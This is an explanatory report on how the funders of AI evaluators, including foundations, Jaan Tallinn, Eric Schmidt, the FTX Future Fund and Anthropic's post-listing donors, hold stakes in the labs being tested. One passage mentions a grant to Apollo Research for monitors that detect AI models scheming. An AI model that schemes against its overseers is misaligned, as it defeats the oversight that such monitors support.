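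For evaluation, the charities' loss of voting power is more important. In 2007 the Ford Foundation's investment chief, Linda Strumpf, told the Los Angeles Times that "You can have more influence as an owner". Ford voted on more than 600 shareholder proposals a year and quietly pressed companies to change harmful policies. A charity with voting shares in a lab could similarly support a proposal to give outside testers more access. These two charities would have to rely on Amodei to cast that vote, though they still have a financial interest that could bias their funding decisions.

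It isn't clear that either of them funds evaluators. If one does, its grantees should know about the proxy, because it suggests a closer relationship with Anthropic's management than share ownership alone would.

### What a foundation could do about it

**Selling the shares** is the only remedy that removes the financial interest. Anthropic's shareholders can now do this in practice, once any restrictions on early sales have ended. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in its listing, for about $94 billion. The invented foundation's $7 billion stake would be about 7% of that, and it could sell in stages. A private foundation pays a 1.39% tax on its investment gains, so if the donor had paid almost nothing for the shares, the tax would be about $97 million. That is more than most evaluators will ever receive, but the main cost would be missing any later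 rise in the share price. The foundation would also avoid any later fall, and a financial adviser would probably tell it to sell some of the shares anyway.

The OpenAI Foundation would find this harder because selling a quarter of a company takes years, and people who want a nonprofit to keep control of OpenAI might not want it to sell.

In a blind trust, an outside trustee manages the investments and doesn't tell the owner what they are. Such trusts are used by politicians but suit foundations badly. The donors know which shares went in, so the trust isn't blind until the trustee has sold most of them, and by then the sale itself has removed most of the conflict of interest. A private foundation's staff could also look up the holdings in its public tax return. A foundation could hide the details by investing through pooled funds, but it would pay higher fees and the public would know less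 about its holdings.

A less demanding safeguard is to manage investments and grants separately. The Gates Foundation had what the Los Angeles Times called a strict firewall between its investors and its grantmakers. A firewall can stop an investment manager from calling a grant officer about an awkward report, but everyone can still see that the budget depends on the lab, and the people at the top still oversee both sides. A firewall also makes it harder for a foundation to use its shares to improve companies, as critics in the newspaper's coverage wanted the Gates Foundation to do, because that requires the two sides to talk to each other.

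Publishing the holdings would cost the foundation almost no money, though it would lose some privacy and might draw more criticism. The Gates Foundation's investments had been public for years before reporters compared them with its grants, so publication does little unless somebody reads the lists. Evaluators would read them too, which is a drawback, because an evaluator can't soften a report to protect its funder's $7 billion stake in a lab if it doesn't know about the stake. But large holdings tend to leak out anyway, and once evaluators know roughly how much their funder has invested, keeping the figure private mainly disadvantages the people who read their reports.

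A foundation that wants to keep its shares in a lab could at least give an evaluator several years of funding upfront in cash, so that a later fall in the lab's share price would not reduce the grant. But the foundation would then be unable to withhold money if the evaluator's work turned out to be bad.

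## Technology investors who back AI companies and fund safety research

Jaan Tallinn bought shares in AI labs because he feared what they might build, and he funds safety research too. Eric Schmidt and Elon Musk have also put money into both. The Gates Foundation could keep its investment managers separate from its grant officers, but that is impossible when one person does both jobs.

### Tallinn's shares in DeepMind and Anthropic

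Tallinn has invested more than $100 million of his Skype fortune in more than 100 start-ups, including DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023). He said he aimed to "displace money that doesn't care". If a lab was going to exist anyway, he wanted its owners to worry about the risks, but by April 2023 he thought he had failed.

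Such a plan can fail if the company is sold. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which would have ended any influence Tallinn had as an early shareholder. He also had mixed feelings about Anthropic. A biography on doc.surf quotes him as saying that it was great to have a lab focused on safety but that "this is proliferation". He still led its first large funding round. The size of his current stake is not public.

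Tallinn does not appear to have held a seat on Anthropic's board, although some accounts say he did. Anthropic's 2021 announcement calls him the lead investor and mentions no board seat. When Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, became a director in May 2025, the others were Dario and Daniela Amodei, the investor Yasmin Razavi and the software executive Jay Kreps. Start-ups sometimes let a large investor attend board meetings as a non-voting observer, which is easily mistaken for a directorship. Observers still hear confidential plans, so an evaluator that takes Tallinn's money has reason to ask whether he has ever been an observer.

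### "Invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety"

Tallinn described his policy roughly this way in an online exchange with a critic, and gave three reasons for it. Well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so refusing to invest would not stop them. He donates more when he is richer. And his donations are needed most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares should do best.

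The third reason makes the shares a kind of insurance. Tallinn would have more to give safety researchers if AI advanced quickly, and would lose money if it stalled, when they would need less. But the insurance would fail if an accident or a damning evaluation made a lab's shares collapse just when the need for safety work became obvious.

The first reason depends on what would have happened if he had not invested. Tallinn was sure venture capitalists would have replaced his money, perhaps at a better price for Anthropic, though he thought investors known to care about safety might have helped its founders recruit. If he is right, he did little to speed Anthropic up. He may also have done little to slow it down, because it has since raised far more from ordinary investors. When the critic asked whether the safety work he funded had made up for the extra competition between labs, Tallinn accepted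 that this was an open question.

Tallinn's gains from Anthropic may so far have funded only a small part of his grants. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and Tallinn said that a shortage of ready cash and the price of cryptocurrency had limited his giving. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 should ease the cash shortage. If he starts selling those shares to fund his grants, his giving will depend more on Anthropic's share price.

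The critic's main objection was that an investment looks like an endorsement and makes it socially harder to criticise the company later. Tallinn agreed. He said the worry had made him hesitate, that another potential investor had stayed out largely because of it, and that he had discussed it at the time with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk. Still, a world in which he had declined to invest did not seem obviously better to him.

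Tallinn concedes the objection here but argues that other considerations outweigh it. The critic had also suggested that he publish his concerns about a company before investing, for prospective employees to read. Tallinn answered that investors outside AI almost never worry that a start-up will do more harm than good, but he did not take up the suggestion. Publishing his concerns would have taken little effort, and it would have made later criticism less awkward because they would already be on record.

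Tallinn has continued to call for limits on AI development. He signed the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. His published grant priorities include speed limits on AI development, certification of data centres and a global off-switch, all of which could cost Anthropic money. The critic thought these proposals too complicated to put real pressure on the labs. Even so, they would be strange priorities for someone who mainly wanted to protect his shares.

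Tallinn is also more open about his giving than most donors. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, he made a public commitment for 2020 to 2024, and he published an overview of his philanthropy for each of those years. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list omits about half of his giving.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund does not pay grants itself and generally does not track what grantees do afterwards. A sister company, whose main client is Jaan Tallinn, pays the grants awarded to for-profit companies.

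An application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund normally needs approval from a "speculator" first. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers picks the speculators, who can stay anonymous. Speculators can approve small, fast grants, and their approval guarantees the applicant a place in the main round. According to the fund, more than 95% of the applications considered in past rounds had a speculator's approval.

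A panel of "recommenders" then judges the applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists twelve for 2025, three of them anonymous. Each recommender draws a curve for every applicant, showing how much good the next dollar would do as the grant grows, and adjusts the curves after talking to the others. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much of his money he would trust each of them to direct. Software combines all these curves into a set of grants.

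To see how the curves work, suppose a recommender has $500,000 to give. The first dollar to evaluator A is worth 10 points, and the value of each further dollar falls steadily to zero at $1 million. For evaluator B, the value starts at 6 points and falls steadily to zero at $600,000. Each dollar goes where it is worth most, so A receives the first $400,000, at which point its next dollar is also worth 6 points. A and B then split the remaining $100,000 equally, which leaves A with $450,000 and B with $50,000.

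The fund designed the process to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about, even if the others are not. This gives some protection to an evaluator that has annoyed Anthropic, because it needs only one enthusiastic recommender.

Tallinn still has a great deal of control. Besides choosing speculators and weighting the recommenders, he could make final adjustments to the 2025 grants, and he may fund things the process turned down. The published figures don't show his adjustments separately, so if he cut an evaluator's grant because the evaluator had embarrassed Anthropic, outsiders could not tell whether the cut came from him or from a panel. There is no evidence that he has done so.

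The recommenders also have conflicts of interest. Two of the six on the main panel in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which received a recommendation of $1.6 million. The main panel recommended only $46,000 of that, and a separate panel on AI and freedom recommended nearly all the rest. This suggests that the two may have stood aside, but the announcement does not mention recusal.

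### The evaluators Tallinn has funded

The table adds up the Survival and Flourishing Fund's funding recommendations for seven groups that test models or study their dangerous abilities. FAR.AI looks for weaknesses in models' safeguards, Palisade Research studies dangerous behaviour in AI agents, and SecureBio tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, alongside other work on pandemics. The fund lists recommendations, not payments, so some of the money may never have reached the groups.

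| Group | Tallinn's grants, 2022–2026 | Tallinn's matching pledges | Moskovitz's grants, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $4.67 million | $0.82 million | $0.77 million |
| METR, including its time as ARC Evals | $4.35 million | $1.85 million | None |
| Redwood Research | $2.37 million | None | None |
| SecureBio | $1.59 million | None | $0.90 million |
| Palisade Research | $1.45 million | $1.12 million | $1.36 million |
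| Apollo Research | $0.90 million | None | $0.31 million |
| Epoch AI | $0.70 million | None | $0.54 million |

Of METR's $4.35 million, $3.2 million came from a single recommendation in the first half of 2023, when METR was still ARC Evals. The team published its first results on GPT-4 and Claude that March. Tallinn's money must have mattered far more to METR then than it does now. If a funder's shares in Anthropic ever made METR cautious, it was most likely during that period.

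The matching pledges work against this kind of dependence. In 2025 Tallinn offered METR $548,000, but $428,000 of it was a pledge to match other people's donations dollar for dollar until the end of September 2026. METR could collect the full amount only by raising $428,000 from other donors. The fund says one purpose of these pledges is to make its grantees more independent.

Tallinn's other grants make it harder to believe that he gives to protect Anthropic. In 2025 the fund recommended $371,000 of his money for AI Lab Watch, which tracked the labs' safety failings. In 2026 it recommended $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz for PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Holly Elmore says Coefficient Giving refuses to fund her group, PauseAI US, because it wants to serve Anthropic. Moskovitz's grant does not refute her, because PauseAI Global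 is a separate organisation and the money came through a different fund. But he was evidently willing to let his money go to a campaign that would badly hurt Anthropic if it succeeded.

Tallinn is also trying to get labs to inspect each other. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million, at least $5 million of it promised by Tallinn, for whoever starts independently supervised inspections between frontier labs. The inspections would look for security risks such as leaks before a model's release. Inspectors from a rival lab would know what to look for and would not depend on donors, but independent supervision matters because they would have a reason to find fault.

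### Eric Schmidt

Eric Schmidt, who ran Google from 2001 to 2011, joined a €105 million round for the French lab Mistral in June 2023, two years after he invested in Anthropic. Neither company disclosed how much he invested.

His philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, announced $10 million for AI safety research in February 2025, divided among 27 projects. OpenAI gave the researchers access to its models, so a project could have a donor with shares in Anthropic and in-kind support from Anthropic's main rival. The donor and OpenAI have opposing interests in any comparison between the labs, but both would benefit from a finding that frontier AI as a whole is not too dangerous to sell.

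Schmidt differs from Tallinn mainly in his access to government. From 2019 to 2021 he chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president. In its final report, the commission urged the government to raise its spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman. It found no sign that he had broken ethics rules.

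Those investments matter more than Schmidt's grants to safety researchers. If an evaluator takes $300,000 from Schmidt Sciences, it can publish its methods so that others can repeat the tests, but nobody can rerun a commission to see what it would have recommended under a different chairman. Members of such bodies usually disclose their holdings to government ethics officials, who can then enforce the rules, but readers of the final report can't judge for themselves whether those holdings pose a conflict.

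### Elon Musk

In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn had helped to found. The institute used the gift to start one of the first grant programmes for AI safety, and that July it awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects. Open Philanthropy added $1.2 million. In December Musk helped to found OpenAI, and his lawyer said in court that he later gave it $38 million. He founded his own lab, xAI, in 2023, and it raised $6 billion in a single round in May 2024.

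Musk went from funding safety research to owning a lab, and for a time his interests as a critic and a competitor coincided. In March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause, as Tallinn did, and registered xAI as a company the same month. A pause would have held back OpenAI and Google while xAI was still hiring. Musk had warned about AI for almost a decade, so he may well have meant what he signed, but nobody could tell from the signature alone which motive lay behind it.

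The institute now grades the labs, which allows a rough check on whether its donors and founders influence it. Its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025 gave Anthropic a C+, the highest grade awarded, and Musk's xAI a D. Favoritism could explain Anthropic's grade, since an Anthropic investor co-founded the institute, but xAI's grade is the opposite of what favoritism toward Musk, a past donor, would produce. However, his gift was ten years old by then, and a panel of outside experts assigned the grades. Musk is not known to have funded METR, Apollo or Epoch AI.

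### The AI Safety Fund

Tallinn and Schmidt also paid into the AI Safety Fund alongside the labs. The Frontier Model Forum launched the fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from four companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four philanthropic donors (Tallinn, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation and Schmidt). The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* lists Schmidt by name, while later notices list Schmidt Sciences. None of these documents gives the amount each donor paid.

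The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, at first administered the fund independently of the labs, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the money directly since then, according to its *AI Safety Fund*. The Forum, an industry body that answers to the labs, therefore now controls a fund that pays for tests of their models.

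The Frontier Model Forum announced 11 grants in December 2025, chosen from more than 100 proposals. Apollo's grant was for building monitors that detect scheming, and SecureBio's was for testing whether AI agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm. Meridian was in charge when the calls for proposals went out in late 2024, and the Forum announced the grants after the handover. It is unclear which organisation made the final choices, because the Forum describes the review only as rigorous and does not name the reviewers.

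Tallinn had already supported several of these grantees directly, including Apollo, FAR.AI and SecureBio (see the table above). The British company Faculty, which received a grant to automate tests for biological risks, had earlier used a donation from him to hire AI safety experts, according to Fortune (2020).

Pooling can weaken a donor's influence. The average grant was about $460,000. If the eight donors paid equal shares, which is only a guess, Anthropic's part would be about $57,000. If Anthropic paid in advance and someone else chose the grantees, it could not take back its share from an evaluator it disliked or promise more to one it favoured. Both conditions probably held while Meridian ran the fund, but they are more doubtful now that the Forum runs it.

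Pooling donations doesn't reduce the influence of interests that the donors share. If the same guess is right, the four companies together supplied half of every grant. They compete with each other, but they would all prefer tests that are cheap to pass and don't lead to a ban. A fund run by their own industry body could favour research on better monitoring over research on whether to release a model, without any single company asking for it. The fund's published aims include independent evaluations of dangerous abilities, so it has not avoided awkward subjects altogether.

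The AI Safety Fund pools its donors' money, which spreads their influence over grants but hides how much each donor contributed to a given grant. Nobody outside the fund can work out how much of its grant to Apollo came from Tallinn, Anthropic or OpenAI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets Tallinn, its main donor, shape its grants, but it publishes his share, so anyone can look up what it recommended from him to Apollo.

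Layers of funds make it harder to trace an evaluator's money to its donors. Lightcone Commons, a fund announced in 2026, drew its first money from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the Long-Term Future Fund and others. The Long-Term Future Fund had received recommendations for $2.8 million from Tallinn between 2021 and 2023. An evaluator with a grant from Lightcone Commons could truthfully name one funder while receiving Tallinn's money by two routes, through his own contribution and through the Long-Term Future Fund's. Pooled funds could fix most of this problem by publishing each donor's contribution and the names of the people who choose the grants.

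## FTX's Anthropic stake and the Future Fund's grants

Tallinn invested again in Anthropic's second funding round, but Sam Bankman-Fried led it and put in much more, about $500 million. Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and owned the trading firm Alameda Research. In 2022 he also paid for the FTX Future Fund, whose grantees included AI safety researchers. One of the FTX grants that year went to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where METR began. By the end of the year FTX was bankrupt, its grantees did not know whether they would have to return the money, and lawyers working for its creditors controlled the Anthropic shares.

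### The investment in Anthropic

Alameda made the investment in October 2021, before Anthropic released Claude. Anthropic announced the whole $580 million round the following spring and said Bankman-Fried had led it. Two of his senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also invested, as did Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which had both invested in the first round.

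The $500 million bought about 44.5 million preferred shares, or 13.56% of the company, according to *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. That is about 16 times the percentage that Moskovitz and Tuna probably held in early 2025. By February 2024 FTX's stake had fallen to 7.84%, according to a court filing cited in The Block's *FTX seeks permission to speedily sell 8% stake in Anthropic*. FTX had not sold any shares by then, so its stake presumably shrank because Anthropic issued new shares to later investors.

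Anthropic's announcement did not describe the shares' voting rights or mention a board seat. Preferred shares usually put their owners ahead of ordinary shareholders if a company is sold or closed, but they don't always carry votes. Bankman-Fried may have had more influence through the size of his investment than through any votes. His $500 million was about 71% of the money Anthropic had announced raising in its first two rounds, and a young company that expects to need more money has good reason to keep such an investor happy.

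### The Future Fund

The Future Fund launched in late February 2022 with a first-year target of between $100 million and $1 billion in giving. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to its own update (FTX Future Fund, 2022). Of these, 76 were for AI and totaled $20 million. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reported that the fund put its total awards at $160 million by September.

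Bankman-Fried's fortune supported both an AI lab and people worried about such labs, but most of the money went to the lab. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that FTX gave or promised over $530 million to more than 70 AI organisations. That total includes $500 million for Anthropic, so all the others together were given or promised roughly $30 million.

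Very little of this money paid directly for tests of AI models, because hardly anyone was doing that work in early 2022. The clearest examples are $50,000 in competition prizes for detecting whether a neural network would suddenly change its behaviour under hidden conditions, and $30,000 in competition prizes for research on making models harder to fool.

Larger sums went to organisations that now test models or once housed people who did:

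- The Center for AI Safety received $6.5 million, according to Nover, in *Hard Numbers*.
- ARC received $1.25 million. It has not said how much of this, if any, was for its evaluation team.
- SecureBio received $1.2 million, but for staff working on DNA screening, early warning of disease outbreaks and protective equipment.

(The fund also gave $250,000 to Apollo Academic Surveys, which collects the views of academic experts and is not the evaluator Apollo Research.)

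Bankman-Fried would have found it hard to steer the AI grants towards people friendly to Anthropic, because his staff chose so few of them. The fund had given more than 100 outsiders, called regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each. Regrantors proposed grants, which the staff checked for possible harm and conflicts of interest and usually approved within 72 hours. Of the 76 AI grants, 60 came through regrantors, 15 came through an open call for applications, and the staff found one themselves. Bankman-Fried could still have ended the whole programme, and the fund paid regrantors partly according to how good it judged their choices to be.

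The fund's staff seem to have been less strict about conflicts of interest involving their own ties to grantees. Kahn reported that the fund gave $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, another grantmaker. Longview's advisers included Nick Beckstead, the Future Fund's chief executive, and Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism and also advised the Future Fund. Neither the update nor Kahn's article describes a recusal.

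### The collapse of November 2022

In early November the news site CoinDesk described a potential conflict of interest between FTX and Alameda. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, but FTX had already spent, invested, given away or promised much of the money. Prosecutors later accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from customers to cover Alameda's losses, and he received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

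The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022). In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that they could no longer process grants and expected many promised grants to go unpaid. They also had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that financed the fund. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

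Grantees had little hope of collecting money they had been promised but not yet paid, because FTX's customers wanted the same money. The news organisation ProPublica had a $5 million grant from another Bankman-Fried foundation, to be paid in three parts. It received the first in February 2022 and later learned that the other two, due in 2023 and 2024, were on hold. An evaluator that had hired staff in expectation of such payments would have had to find other funding or let them go.

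FTX's collapse also deprived Anthropic of its largest backer in the same week that safety researchers lost a major funder. Both Anthropic and the researchers had to look for new money in a field with few large donors. Nothing that Anthropic did or any evaluator published could have caused or prevented the cryptocurrency exchange's failure.

Grantees could have checked the fund more carefully, as at least one applicant did. Our World in Data, a research publisher, applied and received an offer, which Kahn put at $7.5 million, but its trustees turned the money down after due diligence. Its director did not say what the trustees had found.

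Some people close to Bankman-Fried also had doubts. In the discussion under the resignation letter, a former Alameda employee wrote that Bankman-Fried had shown "a flagrant disregard for legal structures and safeguards" years earlier. Another person who had left Alameda at the same time disputed parts of this history. A critic alleged that the basic complaints had circulated among leaders of effective altruism, but did not allege that anyone at the fund knew of a fraud. If the critic is right, this counts against the argument that grantmakers in a small field can rely on personal acquaintance, because the acquaintances knew of the complaints and most of the people who took the money did not.

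### The estate's power to recover grants

When a company goes bankrupt, an estate takes over its property and uses it to pay creditors. Under section 548 of the US Bankruptcy Code, the estate can also recover money that the company transferred to others in the two years before it filed. To do so, it must show either that the company meant to cheat its creditors, or that the company was in serious financial trouble at the time and got less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return. State laws often cover a longer period.

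Grants are especially vulnerable to this rule because the donor gets nothing in return that creditors could sell. A recipient that acted in good faith can keep the money only to the extent that it gave something of value for it. The Future Fund was less than nine months old when FTX filed for bankruptcy, so all its grants fell within the two-year period.

After FTX failed, Anthropic was in a much safer position than the safety researchers who had received FTX money and might have to repay it. Anthropic had sold shares for its $500 million, so it could keep the cash while the estate kept the shares.

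The estate's lawyers tried to recover the largest gifts first. *FTX Examiner Report*, a post from Open Philanthropy's legal team, quotes a court-appointed examiner who found in 2024 that the lawyers had listed more than 1,200 charitable donations and collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing anyone. They had also concluded that the smallest gifts would cost more to recover than they were worth. That probably spared many of the Future Fund's grantees, since 119 of its first 262 awards were under $50,000 and totaled only $2 million. But the post's author knew of many people with grants below $50,000 who had received letters asking for the money back.

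The Center for AI Safety's $6.5 million was large enough for the FTX estate to pursue, and Nover reported in late 2023 that the estate was looking into whether it could recover the money.

In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC wrote that its $1.25 million grant "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. Without waiting to be asked, it said it would set the money aside until it could return it responsibly. ARC called the decision easy for itself, because it had not spent most of the grant and other supporters would replace the funding. It thought the decision was harder for groups that had already spent the money on projects they would not otherwise have started. In 2024 ARC returned the grant to the FTX estate, minus legal and administrative costs.

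Good Ventures may have been one of those other supporters. According to its *Alignment Research Center* (2022), it awarded ARC $1.25 million over two years in the month FTX collapsed, the same amount ARC was giving up. The grant notice doesn't describe the money as a replacement, and the grant followed an earlier one in March, so the match could be a coincidence. Either way, ARC gave up money from one Anthropic investor and received money from another's foundation. ARC's evaluation team published its first results on Claude four months later, when Bankman-Fried could no longer reward or punish anyone for them.

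Moskovitz's money also differs legally from Bankman-Fried's. If Anthropic's shares collapsed, an evaluator funded by a solvent donor might lose future grants but could keep the money it had already received. The same is true of grants from Anthropic's founders and staff, who own their shares lawfully. But section 548 doesn't require theft, so if an honest donor borrowed heavily against lab shares, gave money away while insolvent and then went bankrupt, grantees could still have to return it.

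### The sale of the Anthropic shares

For more than a year after FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy estate was one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. The estate's duty was to get money for FTX's creditors, regardless of the effect on Anthropic's mission. In February 2024 John Ray, who had replaced Bankman-Fried as chief executive, asked the bankruptcy court for permission to sell the stake at auction or privately.

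The estate sold about two-thirds of the shares to 24 buyers that March, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. It sold the rest in a second round, according to Bitcoinist's *FTX offloads Anthropic shares in $450 million sale*. The shares sold for about $30 each in both rounds, compared with the roughly $11 Alameda had paid. The Fidelity figure in the table comes from Coinspeaker's *FTX Offloads Two-Thirds of Anthropic Stake for $884M amid Bankruptcy Proceedings*.

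| Sale in 2024 | Buyer | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|
| First | ATIC Third International Investment, of Abu Dhabi | $500 million |
| First | Jane Street | About $100 million |
| First | Funds managed by Fidelity | $44 million |
| First | Others, including the Ford Foundation | About $240 million |
| Second | G Squared, a venture capital fund | About $135 million |
| Second | Others, mostly hedge funds and investment companies | About $317 million |

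The sales worked against Tallinn's hope that a lab's owners would worry about the risks of AI. The largest block of shares in Anthropic's second round went from an AI safety donor to an Abu Dhabi investment company, trading firms and hedge funds. The buyers may also care about safety, but the estate had no duty to check. A lab can choose its first investors for their values, but it can't count on them to remain its owners.

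The $1.34 billion from the two sales went to the estate, which had pledged in January 2024 to repay customers 100% of what their holdings were worth when FTX collapsed, according to cryptonewz (2024). Fortune's *FTX just sold nearly $2 billion of SOL at a steep discount* (2024) explained that the judge had ruled that each claim was worth what FTX owed on the day it filed for bankruptcy. A customer who had held one unit of the cryptocurrency SOL could therefore claim only $16 for it, about 9% of its market price by April 2024.

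ARC had said in 2022 that it might reconsider returning its grant if FTX customers were unexpectedly repaid in full. It returned the money even though the FTX estate was by then promising full repayment. The estate could make that promise partly because it had sold its Anthropic shares for about $836 million more than Alameda paid for them.

The estate missed most of the rise in Anthropic's value. At the closing price of $97.17 on 19 November 2026, the shares would have been worth $43.3 billion, or 32 times what the estate got for them, according to Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026). (The calculation counts ten of today's shares for each one the estate sold, which implies that Anthropic split its shares before listing.)

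Those gains belong to the buyers, if they kept their shares. A few days before the listing, *Sam Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026) named Jane Street among the likely winners. Jane Street's 3.3 million shares would have been worth about $3.2 billion at that November closing price.

METR's donors also include individuals at Jane Street. The firm's purchase of Anthropic shares doesn't mean these donors own any themselves, but their pay or the value of their stake in the firm may rise with its profits. Coinspeaker reported that a senior Jane Street employee had separately bought $20 million of the shares for himself, but no public evidence connects him to METR. METR could largely settle this by asking these donors whether they hold Anthropic shares, directly or through the firm, and publishing the answers without names.

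## Donations from Anthropic's founders and staff after the stock-market listing

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, about half of its staff have pledged some of theirs, and the company is adding stock of its own. At the listing price, these commitments are worth roughly $250 billion, a tiny fraction of which could fund the evaluators that test Claude. Most of the money can't reach a nonprofit before 2027 because the donors can't yet sell their shares.

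### The listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above its marketed range of $70 to $78, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic offered 980 million shares, and the banks' option to buy more brought the total to 1.127 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day and closed at $97.17. By 23 November they had fallen to $87.64.

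The listing made the founders and staff much richer on paper but gave them little cash. The listing and a private sale to seven companies, including Google and Nvidia, brought in nearly $120 billion, but only about $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders, according to Zinner. In February, Anthropic had already let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, Transformer reported.

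Most holders must now wait up to 180 days, until about 17 May 2027, to sell their shares, though this could end sooner, after Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. The founders must wait up to a year, though some of their shares are eligible for release around May. Many employees can't give away most of their shares during this period either.

### Which promises are binding

The founders' pledges are the largest and the easiest to break. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued them at $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its filing, and the founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. A founder who backed out would face embarrassment but no lawsuit. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few tech executives have "actually managed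 to empty the safe".

Anthropic matches staff donations, adding three shares for each one that a longer-serving employee pledges and one for each that a newer employee pledges. The matching shares are Class N, which have no vote on ordinary matters but generally turn into voting shares when the owner sells them to an outsider. A charity can therefore raise as much money from them as from ordinary shares, but can't use them to vote on how Anthropic treats outside testers. An employee's gift becomes irrevocable no later than when the shares reach a charity or a donor-advised fund.

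The match also costs Anthropic's other shareholders, who own a smaller percentage each time the company issues new stock. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic showed prospective investors a large non-cash expense related to its giving.

The Public Benefit Fund is Anthropic's own project. The company's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced in October that the fund would receive 5% of Anthropic's shares. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. KSL's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* reported that the plan still needed stockholders' approval. Stockholders presumably approved it, since the filing shows that Anthropic contributed 846.8 million shares.

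Anthropic still controls those shares, because the fund is a company it owns outright. It chose a company over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. When EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) came out, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money. A month later, it still had no timetable for paying anything out.

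Unlike an American charity, a company of this kind doesn't have to publish a list of its grants. If the fund ever paid an evaluator, the money would in effect come from the lab. The fund would also gain from a higher share price. If the price rose 50% from the baseline and the board added the extra 2%, the fund's value would more than double.

### Estimates of the total

Published estimates range from $38 billion to $370 billion, mostly because they count different things at different share prices. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, published the largest in a May 2026 blog post. Smith describes that post. TechCrunch published another estimate on the first day of trading, and Canelakes updated it four days later.

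| Estimate by | Date in 2026 | What it counts | Main assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | March | Founders' pledges | Anthropic worth $380 billion, each founder owning 1.8% | $37.8 billion |
| Ransohoff | May | New philanthropic assets from Anthropic and OpenAI | Both companies list as planned | $370 billion |
| TechCrunch | 19 November | Staff pledges, the match and the Public Benefit Fund | $95 a share | $156 billion |
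| Pollard | 22 November | Founders' pledges | $83 a share | $112 billion |
| Canelakes | 23 November | Same as TechCrunch | $87.64 a share | $144 billion |

Transformer and Pollard estimated the value of the same promise eight months apart. The later estimate was roughly three times the earlier one because Anthropic's value had quadrupled, while the founders' percentage of the company had probably shrunk.

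TechCrunch's total consists of about $80 billion for the Public Benefit Fund, $23 billion in staff pledges and $53 billion in matching shares. It leaves out the founders. The match averages 2.3 times the pledges, which implies that about two-thirds of the pledged stock belongs to longer-serving employees who qualify for the higher rate.

At $83 a share, the TechCrunch items come to about $136 billion. Adding Pollard's $112 billion for the founders gives $248 billion, or about 17% of the company. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic said the earlier pledges and the fund would together commit roughly 20% of its shares, which is close to this total.

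It is much harder to estimate how fast the money will move. Ransohoff's post suggested at least $37 billion a year, assuming donors spend 10% of $370 billion annually. Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that this pace would equal four or five Gates Foundations but less than a tenth of all American giving. Donors don't have to give that fast, however, because donor-advised funds have no minimum payout. The estimate also includes OpenAI, whose foundation makes its own decisions.

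### One share on its way to an evaluator

If an engineer who joined Anthropic early donates one share priced at $87.64 and Anthropic adds three more, the four shares are worth about $350.

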